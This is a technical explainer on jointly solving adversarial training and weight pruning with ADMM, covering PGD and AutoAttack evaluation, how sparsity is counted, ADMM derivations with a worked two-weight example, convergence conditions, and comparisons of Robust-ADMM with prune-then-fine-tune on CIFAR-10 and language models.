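# Adversarial training and weight pruning solved jointly with ADMM

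## Adversarial training, pruning, and why they are hard to combine

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network get it wrong. With images, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training, the standard defense, trains the network on images altered this way. Pruning shrinks a network by setting most of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to zero.

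Some devices need networks that are both robust to adversarial attacks and small. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, give the examples of phones, medical wearables, drones and self-driving cars, where mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign does real harm. Memory is often the bottleneck on such hardware. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, report that fetching one weight from off-chip memory takes 640 picojoules, compared with about 4 for a multiplication. They calculate that a network with a billion connections running 20 times a second would draw 12.8 watts for memory access alone, far more than a phone can supply.

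### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small, where x is an image, y its correct label, and L a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

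The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the perturbation δ in an allowed set S that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation.

The set S depends on the dataset, and four datasets are common in this field. CIFAR-10 holds small color photographs in ten classes, and its usual limit is 8/255. Each color value of a pixel runs from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift every value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, normally has the same limit. ImageNet has much larger photographs and a thousand classes, and its limit is commonly 4/255. MNIST consists of handwritten digits in near-pure black and white, so its limit can be as large as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

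Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating one update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The attack starts from a random point within the limit around the original image. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights fixed, and keeps only the sign, so every pixel value moves by the same step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value that is past the limit back to the limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 levels each, a total of 14, so the attack can reach the limit of 8 and still have steps left to change direction.

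The network then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the true worst case is a valid descent direction for the outer problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, since the networks are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computing time.

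Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, was 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that the loss of clean accuracy remains substantial when the robust and ordinary networks share an architecture. Robust accuracy has risen since 2017 but is still well below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% on CIFAR-10, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists their network as first on the public leaderboard RobustBench. So the dense network is already some way from fully robust before it is pruned.

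### Why the choice of attack matters

PGD is also used to test robustness, but when the attack fails, the network may be robust or the attack may have got stuck. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many overestimates of robustness to PGD's fixed step size, which can be wrong for a given network, and to the usual cross-entropy loss. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, which gives PGD no direction in which to change the input. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can therefore make the attack fail without changing any of the network's decisions.

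Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss that rescaling the outputs does not affect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 networks, the accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack has since become the standard tool of RobustBench.

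The largest drops were mostly in unusual defenses. Plain adversarial training held up much better, with the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network falling from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Bartoldson and colleagues report that the gap shrinks to about one point with a stronger form of PGD (40 steps and a better loss). Competing pruning methods often differ by no more than a few points, so comparing a PGD figure from one paper with an AutoAttack figure from another doesn't show which method is better.

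### Pruning, and how papers count it

Magnitude pruning, the oldest pruning rule still in wide use, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, on the assumption that the network depends on them least. Han and colleagues used it to cut VGG-16, a convolutional network for ImageNet, from 138 million weights to 10.3 million with no loss of clean accuracy.

Pruning can remove single weights or whole filters, the small pattern detectors that make up a convolutional layer. Removing filters leaves an ordinary, narrower network that runs faster on any chip. Removing single weights leaves matrices of the original shape with many zeros, which give only a limited speedup on ordinary hardware, as Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Pruning*. However, single-weight pruning preserves accuracy better at the same sparsity, which is the share of weights set to zero. Most of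 the high-sparsity results concern single weights, so "100 times smaller" in those results does not mean "100 times faster".

Papers report the amount of pruning in different ways. In *HYDRA*, a paper on pruning with learned importance scores, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe removing 99% of the weights as both a "pruning ratio" of 99% and 100-fold compression. In *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (HARP), Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) use "compression rate" for the share of weights kept, which would be 0.01 for the same amount of pruning.

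| Sparsity | Share kept | Compression | Left of VGG-16's 138 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 10× | 13.8 million |
| 95% | 0.05 | 20× | 6.9 million |
| 99% | 0.01 | 100× | 1.38 million |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 1,000× | 138,000 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% of weights removed cuts the remaining weights by another factor of ten. Other pruning papers also report compression inconsistently. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) gives the example of a network that keeps a tenth of its weights, which has a compression ratio of 10 in one paper and 10% in another. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) notes that "Pruned%" sometimes means the share of weights removed and sometimes the share remaining.

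### Why the two aims pull apart

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one per class. Accuracy on clean images requires each image to be on the right side of a boundary, while robustness requires a whole box around each image to be there. A boundary that separates boxes generally has to bend more than one that separates points. Mądry and colleagues concluded that robustness requires more capacity, meaning roughly a larger network. In their experiments, the adversarial loss fell as they widened their networks. Very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

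Ye and colleagues reproduced the collapse on MNIST. Their smallest version of LeNet, an early and simple convolutional network, reached 98.25% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training it scored 11.35% on both clean and attacked images, the accuracy it would get by labelling every test digit a one. The damage was more gradual on CIFAR-10, where they compared a ResNet-18 (a deeper network with shortcut connections between layers) with a copy one sixteenth as wide. The narrow copy's clean accuracy was about 11 points lower than the full-width network's under ordinary training and about 26 points lower under adversarial training (57.16% against 82.71%). After adversarial training, its robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 34.40%, against 49.31% for the full-width network.

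Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) give some theoretical support for this in *The Cost of Robustness*, which studies how many parameters a network needs to fit N training points in d dimensions while giving a constant answer in a ball around each. The number depends on the ratio r between the radius of the ball and half the distance between the closest points with different labels. If r is below 1/(5N√d), they prove that on the order of √N parameters suffice, up to logarithmic factors, the same as without robustness. For r above 1/(5√d), their construction uses on the order of Nd²r⁴ parameters, and they also prove a lower bound that grows with r. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, the first range ends below one ten-millionth, too small to include any practical perturbation limit. The same pattern holds when counting only nonzero weights, the count that matters for pruning.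 However, these bounds are for fitting worst-case data and do not show how many weights a real VGG-16 could do without.

Ye and colleagues plotted the weights of VGG-16 networks of three sizes and found fewer zeros after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Magnitude pruning does the least harm when many weights are already near zero, so adversarially trained networks may be harder to prune.

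The capacity argument seems right in direction but easy to overstate. The MNIST collapse looks more like a failure of training than a hard limit on what a small network can represent. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of initializing the smallest LeNet, with several optimizers and ten random seeds, and almost every run got stuck. Yet they obtained robust networks of the same size by pruning larger ones. Robustness also depends on more than network size. Bartoldson and colleagues chose the amount and quality of training data better and beat the previous best CIFAR-10 result by a point, with the same training compute and a network a third as large. These results suggest starting with a large network and shrinking it afterwards.

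### Prune, then fine-tune

The simplest way to do that has three stages:

1. Adversarially train a dense network.
2. Prune it once by a simple rule, normally by removing the smallest weights until it reaches the target sparsity.
3. Adversarially train the surviving weights while the pruned ones stay at zero.

Stage 2 produces a mask m, a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights survive. Stage 3 (masked fine-tuning) then minimizes the adversarial loss of θ ⊙ m, the weights multiplied entry by entry by the mask. Han and colleagues introduced the train-prune-retrain sequence for ordinary networks and found retraining critical. It let them prune to about a tenth of the connections before accuracy began to drop, compared with a third without retraining.

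Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*, applied the sequence to robust networks. Their main finding was that the fine-tuning must also be adversarial. When they fine-tuned a robust VGG16 on ordinary images, clean accuracy held up but robust accuracy fell towards zero as pruning went on. With adversarial fine-tuning, their networks at 90% sparsity kept on average 93% of their original clean accuracy and 92.5% of their original robust accuracy under PGD. They pruned in 40 small rounds, fine-tuning after each, which takes more computation than pruning once. Piras and colleagues report that studies comparing the two schedules found negligible differences, so the one-shot version is a fair baseline. It is also convenient because, as Zhao and Wressnegger observe, a staged process can use any improvement in adversarial training without modification.

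Its weak point is stage 2, because the size of a weight is at best indirect evidence of how much the adversarial loss depends on it. Once the mask is fixed, stage 3 cannot restore a weight that stage 2 pruned by mistake.

### One problem instead of three stages

The alternative is to write both demands into a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\theta\|_0\le k$$

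Here ‖θ‖₀ is the number of nonzero weights. For 99% sparsity, k is one hundredth of the total number of weights. Ye and colleagues set a separate limit for each layer. Gradient descent alone cannot enforce these limits, because the count changes only when a weight reaches exactly zero and so provides no useful gradient as the weight shrinks. There are also too many possible patterns of zeros to try them all. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) avoids both problems by switching between adversarial training and projecting the weights onto the set that satisfies the limits.

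The three-stage pipeline addresses the same problem more crudely. Its result also satisfies the limit, and its last stage minimizes the same loss with the zeros fixed in place. If ADMM is followed by the same fine-tuning, any advantage over the pipeline must come from a better choice of which weights to remove or better starting values for the rest.

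## How ADMM enforces a limit on the number of weights

Gradient descent cannot directly limit the number of nonzero weights because that count provides no gradient to follow. A common workaround is to penalize the sum of the weights' absolute values, which does provide one. However, this penalty also shrinks the useful weights, and it is hard to know in advance what penalty strength will give 99% sparsity.

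ADMM limits the number of weights directly, rather than replacing the count with an approximation. It keeps two versions of the weights, one that gradient descent can train freely and one that always satisfies the limit, and pulls them together over many rounds. The method dates from the 1970s. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2018) adapted it to pruning ordinary networks in *A Systematic DNN Weight Pruning Framework using Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, and Robust-ADMM later added an adversarial loss.

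### Splitting the weights in two

Let f(θ) be the training loss and S the set of all weight vectors with at most k nonzero entries. Zhang and colleagues set a limit for each layer, but the formulas are the same, so one limit is enough here. The constraint becomes a function g, which is 0 for any vector in S and infinite for any other. The next step is to give g its own copy of the weights, z:

$$\min_{\theta,z}\ f(\theta)+g(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta=z$$

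This has the same solutions as the original problem, but now θ appears only in the loss and z only in the count. The equation θ = z is all that connects them. The augmented Lagrangian moves that equation into the objective:

$$L_\rho(\theta,z,\Lambda)=f(\theta)+g(z)+\langle\Lambda,\theta-z\rangle+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-z\|^2$$

Λ contains one number per weight, which works as a price on the gap between the weight and its copy. The squared term acts like a spring between the two, and the penalty parameter ρ is its stiffness. Completing the square merges both terms. With u = Λ/ρ,

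$$\langle\Lambda,\theta-z\rangle+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-z\|^2=\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-z+u\|^2-\frac{\rho}{2}\|u\|^2$$

Expanding the right-hand side confirms this, since the cross term is ρ⟨u, θ − z⟩ = ⟨Λ, θ − z⟩ and the two ‖u‖² terms cancel. This is the scaled form, and u is the (scaled) dual variable. ADMM then repeats three updates:

$$\theta^{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\ f(\theta)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-z^t+u^t\|^2$$

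$$z^{t+1}=\Pi_S(\theta^{t+1}+u^t)$$

$$u^{t+1}=u^t+\theta^{t+1}-z^{t+1}$$

The θ-update is ordinary training with ρ(θ − z + u) added to the gradient, which pulls θ towards z − u. The z-update projects θ + u onto the nearest vector that satisfies the limit. The u-update adds the remaining gap, θ − z, to the running total u, so a weight that stays away from its copy in z is pulled more strongly in the next round.

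The quadratic penalty alone can't make θ equal z, so ADMM also keeps u, a running total of the gap between them. If the loss pulls a weight towards 2 and the penalty pulls it towards 0, the weight settles somewhere in between. With u, the pull towards z keeps growing until θ and z agree, at which point ρu exactly cancels the gradient of the loss.

This projection is easy to compute, although projecting onto a nonconvex set is usually hard. Keeping an entry of θ + u unchanged adds nothing to the squared distance, while setting it to zero adds its square. The nearest allowed vector therefore keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values. Magnitude pruning also keeps the largest entries, but ADMM uses the magnitudes of θ + u after training has adjusted the weights to the constraint. If the loss keeps pulling a pruned weight away from zero, its entry in u grows in magnitude, and a later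 projection can keep the weight.

### A network with two weights

Take the loss f(θ) = ½(θ₁ − 3)² + ½(θ₂ − 2)² and allow one nonzero weight. The best answer is (3, 0), with a loss of 2, while (0, 2) has a loss of 4.5. Start the copy at (3, 0) and the dual variable at zero. The θ-update now has an exact solution, and for the second weight, while its copy is zero, it is

$$\theta_2=\frac{2-\rho u_2}{1+\rho}$$

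The first weight stays at 3 as long as its copy does. The table shows the rounds for two values of ρ. The projection compares θ₁ + u₁ with θ₂ + u₂, using u from before the round's dual update.

| Round | θ₂ (ρ = 1) | θ₂ + u₂ (ρ = 1) | θ₂ (ρ = 0.5) | θ₁ + u₁ (ρ = 0.5) | θ₂ + u₂ (ρ = 0.5) | Survivor (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 3 | 1.33 | θ₁ |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.89 | 3 | 2.22 | θ₁ |
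| 3 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.59 | 3 | 2.81 | θ₁ |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.875 | 0.40 | 3 | 3.21 | θ₂ |
| 5 | 0.063 | 1.938 | 2.40 | 4 | 2.40 | θ₁ |
| 6 | 0.031 | 1.969 | 0.53 | 3.33 | 2.94 | θ₁ |
| 7 | 0.016 | 1.984 | 0.35 | 3.11 | 3.29 | θ₂ |

With ρ = 1, the second weight halves every round. The sum of this weight and its dual variable approaches 2 and stays below 3, so the method settles at (3, 0). With ρ = 0.5, the sum passes 3 in the fourth round, and the projection wrongly keeps the second weight. It switches back to the first weight one round later and continues to switch between the two.

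The threshold between the two cases is ρ = 2/3, and the method needs ρ to be at least that large to stay at (3, 0). While the first weight survives, each round replaces u₂ with (u₂ + 2)/(1 + ρ), which climbs towards 2/ρ. If ρ is below 2/3, that limit is greater than 3, so the choice flips and the method cannot stay at (3, 0). It cannot settle at (0, 2) either, because that would require u₁ = 3/ρ, which is more than 2.

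The same reasoning applies to any smooth loss. ADMM can stay at a sparse solution only if, for every removed weight, the magnitude of the loss gradient divided by ρ is no larger than the magnitude of the smallest remaining weight. A small ρ makes this condition hard to meet, and possibly no solution meets it.

A large ρ can instead keep ADMM at the worse answer. If the copy starts at (0, 2), the wrong choice, and ρ = 1, the first weight's sum overtakes the second's in round two, and the method moves to (3, 0). With ρ = 2, the first weight's sum approaches only 1.5, so the method stays at (0, 2), which has a higher loss. The same happens for any ρ of 1.5 or more. ADMM can therefore settle only at the better answer when ρ is from 2/3 to just under 1.5.

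Zhang and colleagues report that real networks also converge slowly or not at all when ρ is too small, and lose accuracy when it is too large. They set ρ to 0.0001 for two small MNIST networks and 0.0015 for AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. Nobody can compute the good range for a network in advance, because it depends on the gradients at a solution that training has not yet found.

### Compared with simpler schemes

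One-shot magnitude pruning solves the example. Training gives (3, 2), and removing the smaller weight leaves (3, 0). This works because the loss is equally sensitive to both weights.

If the loss is instead four times as sensitive to the second weight, so that f(θ) = ½(θ₁ − 3)² + 2(θ₂ − 2)², removing the second weight raises the loss by 8 and removing the first raises it by 4.5. Magnitude pruning still removes the second because it is smaller. ADMM with ρ = 2, started from that same mistake at (3, 0), switches in the fourth round and settles at (0, 2), because the dual variable has accumulated information about the gradient that the weight's size does not provide. With ρ = 3, however, ADMM would keep the mistake, so its advantage over one-shot pruning depends on the penalty.

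Another alternative is projected gradient descent, which projects after every gradient step and has no dual variable. With the original loss, a starting point of (0, 2) and a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient step raises the first weight from 0 to 0.3. This is smaller than 2, so the projection resets it to zero, and the same happens at every later step. The first weight would exceed the second in a single step only if the learning rate were above 2/3. ADMM escapes this point because its dual variable accumulates the gaps across rounds instead of discarding them.

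ADMM with penalty ρ has the same fixed points as projected gradient descent with learning rate 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.001, the equivalent learning rate is 1,000, far too large for training a network. At usable learning rates, projected gradient descent can therefore get stuck on many choices of surviving weights that ADMM would revise.

### Using it on a real network

For a deep network, stochastic gradient descent solves the θ-update only approximately. Zhang and colleagues start from a trained dense network. They initialize z to the network's magnitude-pruned weights and u to zero, and start each round of training from the previous round's weights. On AlexNet, ten rounds took roughly as long as training the original network.

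In practice, ADMM stops before θ and z agree exactly. By then the weights in each layer have separated into a large group near zero and a smaller group well away from it. This prepares the network for magnitude pruning, which guarantees the sparsity by keeping the largest weights in each layer and setting the rest to zero. The pruning raises the loss, and masked fine-tuning brings it back to its earlier level.

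ADMM pruning gave strong results for 2018. AlexNet kept its clean accuracy with 15 times fewer weights after 10 rounds and 21 times fewer after 40, while Han and colleagues' prune-and-retrain method had reached 9 times. On LeNet-5 for MNIST, the reduction was 71 times, compared with 12 for Han's method. Part of this gain may come from the layer budgets. Zhang and colleagues started from budgets in earlier papers and used a binary search to lower them as far as accuracy allowed. Their AlexNet kept 81% of the weights in its first layer and 2.8% of those in its largest. They did not try one-shot pruning with the same budgets, so the comparison can't separate the solver's effect from that of the budgets.

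### What the convergence results assume

ADMM reaches the global optimum for convex problems. A network's loss is not convex, and neither is S, since (3, 0) and (0, 2) each have one nonzero entry but their midpoint has two. Zhang and colleagues, citing the standard 2011 monograph by Boyd and colleagues, note that ADMM on such problems may end at different points depending on the starting values and penalties, and that none of these points is guaranteed to be optimal.

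Later theory proves something weaker, which is convergence to a stationary point, meaning a point that small steps cannot improve. Hong, Luo and Razaviyayn (2016) covered problems in which several variables must agree on a common value or share a resource. They tracked the augmented Lagrangian and showed that it keeps falling. Wang, Yin and Zeng (2015), in *Global Convergence of ADMM in Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization*, extended the approach to many more functions and constraint sets. For pruning, their main conditions come to this:

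- the objective grows without limit as the weights do, which weight decay ensures;
- the gradient of the loss changes at a bounded rate;
- each round solves its subproblems exactly, or with errors that add up to a finite total;
- θ comes last among the variables, just before the dual update.

The sparsity set is less of an obstacle to convergence than it might seem. The convergence proof by Wang and colleagues allows almost any lower semicontinuous function of the variable updated first in each round. The indicator function of the sparsity set, g, is lower semicontinuous because a limit of vectors with at most k nonzero entries also has at most k nonzero entries.

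The other conditions are the problem. Zhang and colleagues project after training, but the required order is the reverse. When θ is updated last, every round ends with ρu equal to minus the gradient of the loss, so u cannot change faster than the gradient does. When the projection comes last, every jump in z also changes u. Swapping the two steps would easily fix this.

The loss is harder to fix. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, have kinks where the gradient jumps. Adversarial training adds more kinks, because the worst perturbation of an image can switch abruptly as the weights change. The θ-update is also inexact, because each step uses only a small batch of images and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. Nothing ensures that these errors add up to a finite total.

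Then there is the size of ρ. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Frontier*, give a convergence result for ELSA, their ADMM method for pruning language models. It requires

$$\frac{\beta^2}{\rho}<\frac{\rho-\mu}{2}$$

where β bounds how fast the gradient changes and μ measures how far the loss is from convex. In the original two-weight example, β = 1 and μ = 0, so the condition is ρ > √2, or about 1.41. The method already settles from 2/3, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the ρ of 0.0001 that Zhang and colleagues used on MNIST, β would have to be below about 0.00007, which is hard to believe of any useful network. There is also a gap in the proof, which treats the constraint set as finite. That is true of quantized weights but not of sparse ones. The gap looks repairable, since the inequality in question carries over to the limit for any closed set.

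These theorems explain what an idealized ADMM does and why ρ matters. They don't guarantee anything for the algorithm people run on networks, with or without an adversarial loss, so the evidence that it works has to come from experiments.

### ADMM at extreme sparsity since 2025

The most demanding recent tests used language models without adversarial inputs. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model's prediction is spread across at each step, so lower is better. The unpruned LLaMA-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, has a perplexity of 5.47 on the WikiText-2 test.

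Many pruning methods for language models prune one layer at a time, making each pruned layer reproduce the original layer's outputs. Some use ADMM for this, because the layer's error is quadratic and the equivalent of the θ-update has an exact solution. *3BASiL* (2026) adds a third block of variables for a low-rank correction and still projects by magnitude. *Two For The Price Of One* (2026) uses a similar split with an objective that accounts for the curvature of the loss.

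ELSA instead applies ADMM to the loss of the whole model, as Zhang and colleagues did. Lee and colleagues report a perplexity of 26.97 for LLaMA-2-7B at 90% sparsity, compared with 248.8 for ALPS, a layer-wise method that also uses ADMM. Much of the gain therefore comes from training on the whole model's loss, which can also be done without ADMM.

ELSA also changes the projection. Plain ADMM ranks weights by the size of θ + u, whereas ELSA ranks them by the square of each entry of θ + u times an estimate of how sharply the loss curves in that direction. The training algorithm already keeps this estimate, so using it adds almost no overhead. On a 3-billion-weight model at 90% sparsity, the change reduced perplexity on a web-text test from 65.41 to 48.69. At 70% sparsity the difference was only 1.2, so magnitude alone seems to become a worse guide to which weights to keep as fewer remain.

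Two groups have compared this with pruning once and retraining, and two have since beaten ELSA with gradual pruning, which removes a few weights at a time while training continues. The two gradual methods are BEST, from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes four of ELSA's five authors, and ETAPS, from *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity for LLaMA-2-7B, with every method training on the same amount of web text, about 67 million tokens. The one-shot method, Wanda, scores each weight by its size and the size of its inputs.

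| Method | Measured by | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda once, then full retraining | Lee and colleagues | 42.40 | 84.30 | 146.37 |
| Wanda once, then full retraining | Randrianantenaina and colleagues | 31.27 | 69.45 | 195.75 |
| ADMM (ELSA) | Lee and colleagues | 26.97 | 38.91 | 55.94 |
| ADMM (ELSA) | Randrianantenaina and colleagues | 27.98 | 33.22 | 55.58 |
| Gradual pruning (ETAPS) | Randrianantenaina and colleagues | 20.98 | 28.56 | 46.13 |
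| Gradual pruning (BEST) | Jang and colleagues | 18.84 | 24.34 | 41.05 |

ADMM beats the one-shot method in both sets of measurements. At 90% sparsity, its lead is about 15 points in one set but 3 in the other, where another group ran the baseline. At 95% and 99%, the lead is large in both sets.

Gradual pruning does better still, and it doesn't have to use more memory. ETAPS required 26 GiB for its weights and training state, against 132 GiB for ELSA, which must store z and u as well as the weights. BEST scores weights with the same curvature estimate as ELSA, so the score probably doesn't explain its lead. BEST also ranks weights across the whole model, whereas ELSA gives every layer the same budget, and BEST coordinates the learning rate with the pruning schedule. The schedule clearly matters, because when Jang and colleagues kept the score but pruned in a single step, perplexity at 90%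 sparsity rose from 11.60 to 14.11, in runs with eight times as much training text.

With that larger budget, even one-step magnitude pruning followed by retraining reached 13.18, less than half of ELSA's figure, although the training text came from a different collection. Differences in training budget can easily dominate a comparison between ADMM and a simple pipeline.

Image classifiers provide a test closer to adversarial training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, use ADMM on a min-max problem in which the inner maximum perturbs the weights instead of the images:

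$$\min_{\|\theta\|_0\le k}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le r}\ f(\theta+\epsilon)$$

The aim is a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. A single gradient step approximates the inner maximum, and the projection and dual update stay the same. With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at 95% sparsity, SAFE had about the same clean accuracy (92.59%) as a gradual magnitude-pruning method that used the same kind of loss (92.50%). At 99% sparsity, SAFE reached 87.47% and gradual pruning 83.74%. ADMM did worse than gradual pruning in the language-model tests, but the baseline here ranked weights by magnitude alone.

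SAFE also gave some protection against adversarial images, which its networks had never trained on. Under a ten-step PGD attack, its CIFAR-10 networks at 90% sparsity had a robust accuracy of 56.43%, compared with 49.81% for plain ADMM. At 98% sparsity, both methods reached about 43%. The attack could change each color value by only 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit, so these figures are far from the robustness that adversarial training aims for.

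## Robust-ADMM: adversarial training and pruning in one loop

Ye and colleagues took the ADMM pruning method of Zhang and colleagues and replaced its ordinary training loss with the adversarial one. Later papers call the result Robust-ADMM, RADMM, Adv-ADMM or AdvPrune. Only the θ-update changes:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\|\theta_i-z_i+u_i\|^2$$

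Here ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value, and i indexes the layers, each with its own limit on nonzero weights. The projection and the dual update involve only weights, not images, so they don't change.

### One round of the algorithm

The published algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image. On CIFAR-10 this means 10 steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255, and on MNIST 40 steps of 0.01 within a limit of 0.3.
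3. Hold the perturbed images fixed and take one step on the weights with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The step lowers the adversarial loss plus the quadratic pull towards z − u.
4. Project θ + u onto the limit, layer by layer, to get the new z.
5. Add the remaining gap between θ and z to the dual variable.

Ye and colleagues set ρ to 0.001 and the number of rounds, K, to 30. If the algorithm is followed literally, it trains on only 30 batches. At the learning rate of 0.0001 that they used for MNIST, Adam would move each weight by roughly 0.003 in total, which is far too little to reshape a network. Each round is more likely a long period of training followed by one projection, as in Zhang and colleagues' original method.

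There is a second problem with the formulas, which mix the unscaled dual variable Λ with the scaled version u = Λ/ρ.

| Form | Pull added to the gradient | Vector to project | Added to the dual variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | Λ + ρ(θ − z) | θ + Λ/ρ | ρ(θ − z) |
| Scaled | ρ(θ − z + u) | θ + u | θ − z |
| As printed | ρ(θ − z + u) | θ + u | ρ(θ − z) |

At ρ = 1 all three agree. At ρ = 0.001, a program that followed the printed formulas would add to u only a thousandth of the gap between a weight and its copy in each round. If that gap stayed constant for 30 rounds, u would reach 3% of the gap instead of 30 times the gap. The projection would then rank weights almost purely by size, and a removed weight would have little chance of returning. The method would amount to repeated magnitude pruning with a weak pull towards zero. The formulas don't show which version produced the published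 results, so a reimplementation needs to use one form consistently.

### Removing weights, columns or filters

The same loop can prune different units, because only the projection depends on what counts as a unit. A convolutional layer with 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in 64 input channels, has 36,864 weights. They fit in a matrix with one row per filter and 576 columns, where each column holds the weights at the same position in every filter. To keep a sixteenth of this layer, the projections work as follows:

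- For single weights, keep the 2,304 entries of θ + u with the largest absolute values.
- For columns, add up the squares in each column and keep the 36 columns with the largest sums.
- For filters, do the same with rows and keep 4.

Keeping the largest groups gives the nearest allowed matrix for the same reason that keeping the largest weights does.

On CIFAR-10, with both VGG-16 and ResNet-18, removing single weights preserved the most clean and robust accuracy, and removing whole filters preserved the least. The size of this advantage is uncertain because Ye and colleagues don't specify whether they matched the three schemes by weight count. Removing a filter also makes one input channel of the next layer useless, so keeping a sixteenth of the filters in every layer leaves far fewer than a sixteenth of the weights.

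### A staged method in practice

Adversarial training and pruning run concurrently within the loop, as Ye and colleagues describe. But, as in ordinary ADMM pruning, the loop alone does not make the unwanted weights exactly zero, and its result depends on the starting network.

Piras and colleagues, who classified 26 methods for robust pruning, put Robust-ADMM among those that prune after training. By their account it has four stages:

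1. Adversarially train a dense network.
2. Run ADMM on that network with the adversarial loss.
3. Remove the smallest weights in each layer, once.
4. Adversarially fine-tune the remaining weights.

Robust-ADMM is the prune-then-fine-tune pipeline with an ADMM stage added before the pruning. Comparing the two measures what that stage adds, provided both get the same amount of training. The ADMM stage is itself adversarial training, so the pipeline without it should get extra epochs to compensate.

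### The comparison with prune-then-fine-tune

The main experiments use filter pruning, with network size expressed as width. The full-size ResNet-18 has width 16, with 64 filters in its first layer and 512 in its last. At width 1, it has 4 filters in its first layer and 32 in its last.

Going from width 16 to width 1 is comparable to 99.6% sparsity, and halving the width removes about 75% of the weights. At width 1, a typical layer has a sixteenth of the filters, and each filter covers a sixteenth of the channels, so the layer has 1/256 of the weights. *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists 11,173,962 parameters for the full ResNet-18. About 44,600 of them, or 0.4%, remain at width 1. The first and last layers shrink less because the numbers of color channels and classes are fixed. For a ResNet, this arithmetic is exact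 only if layers connected by a shortcut keep the same filters.

The table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255, both in percent. The dense width-16 network scored 82.71 / 49.31.

| Widths | Weights removed | ADMM | Prune, then fine-tune | Final width, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 99.6% | 64.17 / 37.99 | 60.26 / 36.18 | 57.16 / 34.40 |
| 8 to 1 | 98.4% | 64.52 / 38.01 | 60.40 / 37.05 | 57.16 / 34.40 |
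| 4 to 1 | 94% | 64.36 / 37.78 | 62.49 / 36.77 | 57.16 / 34.40 |
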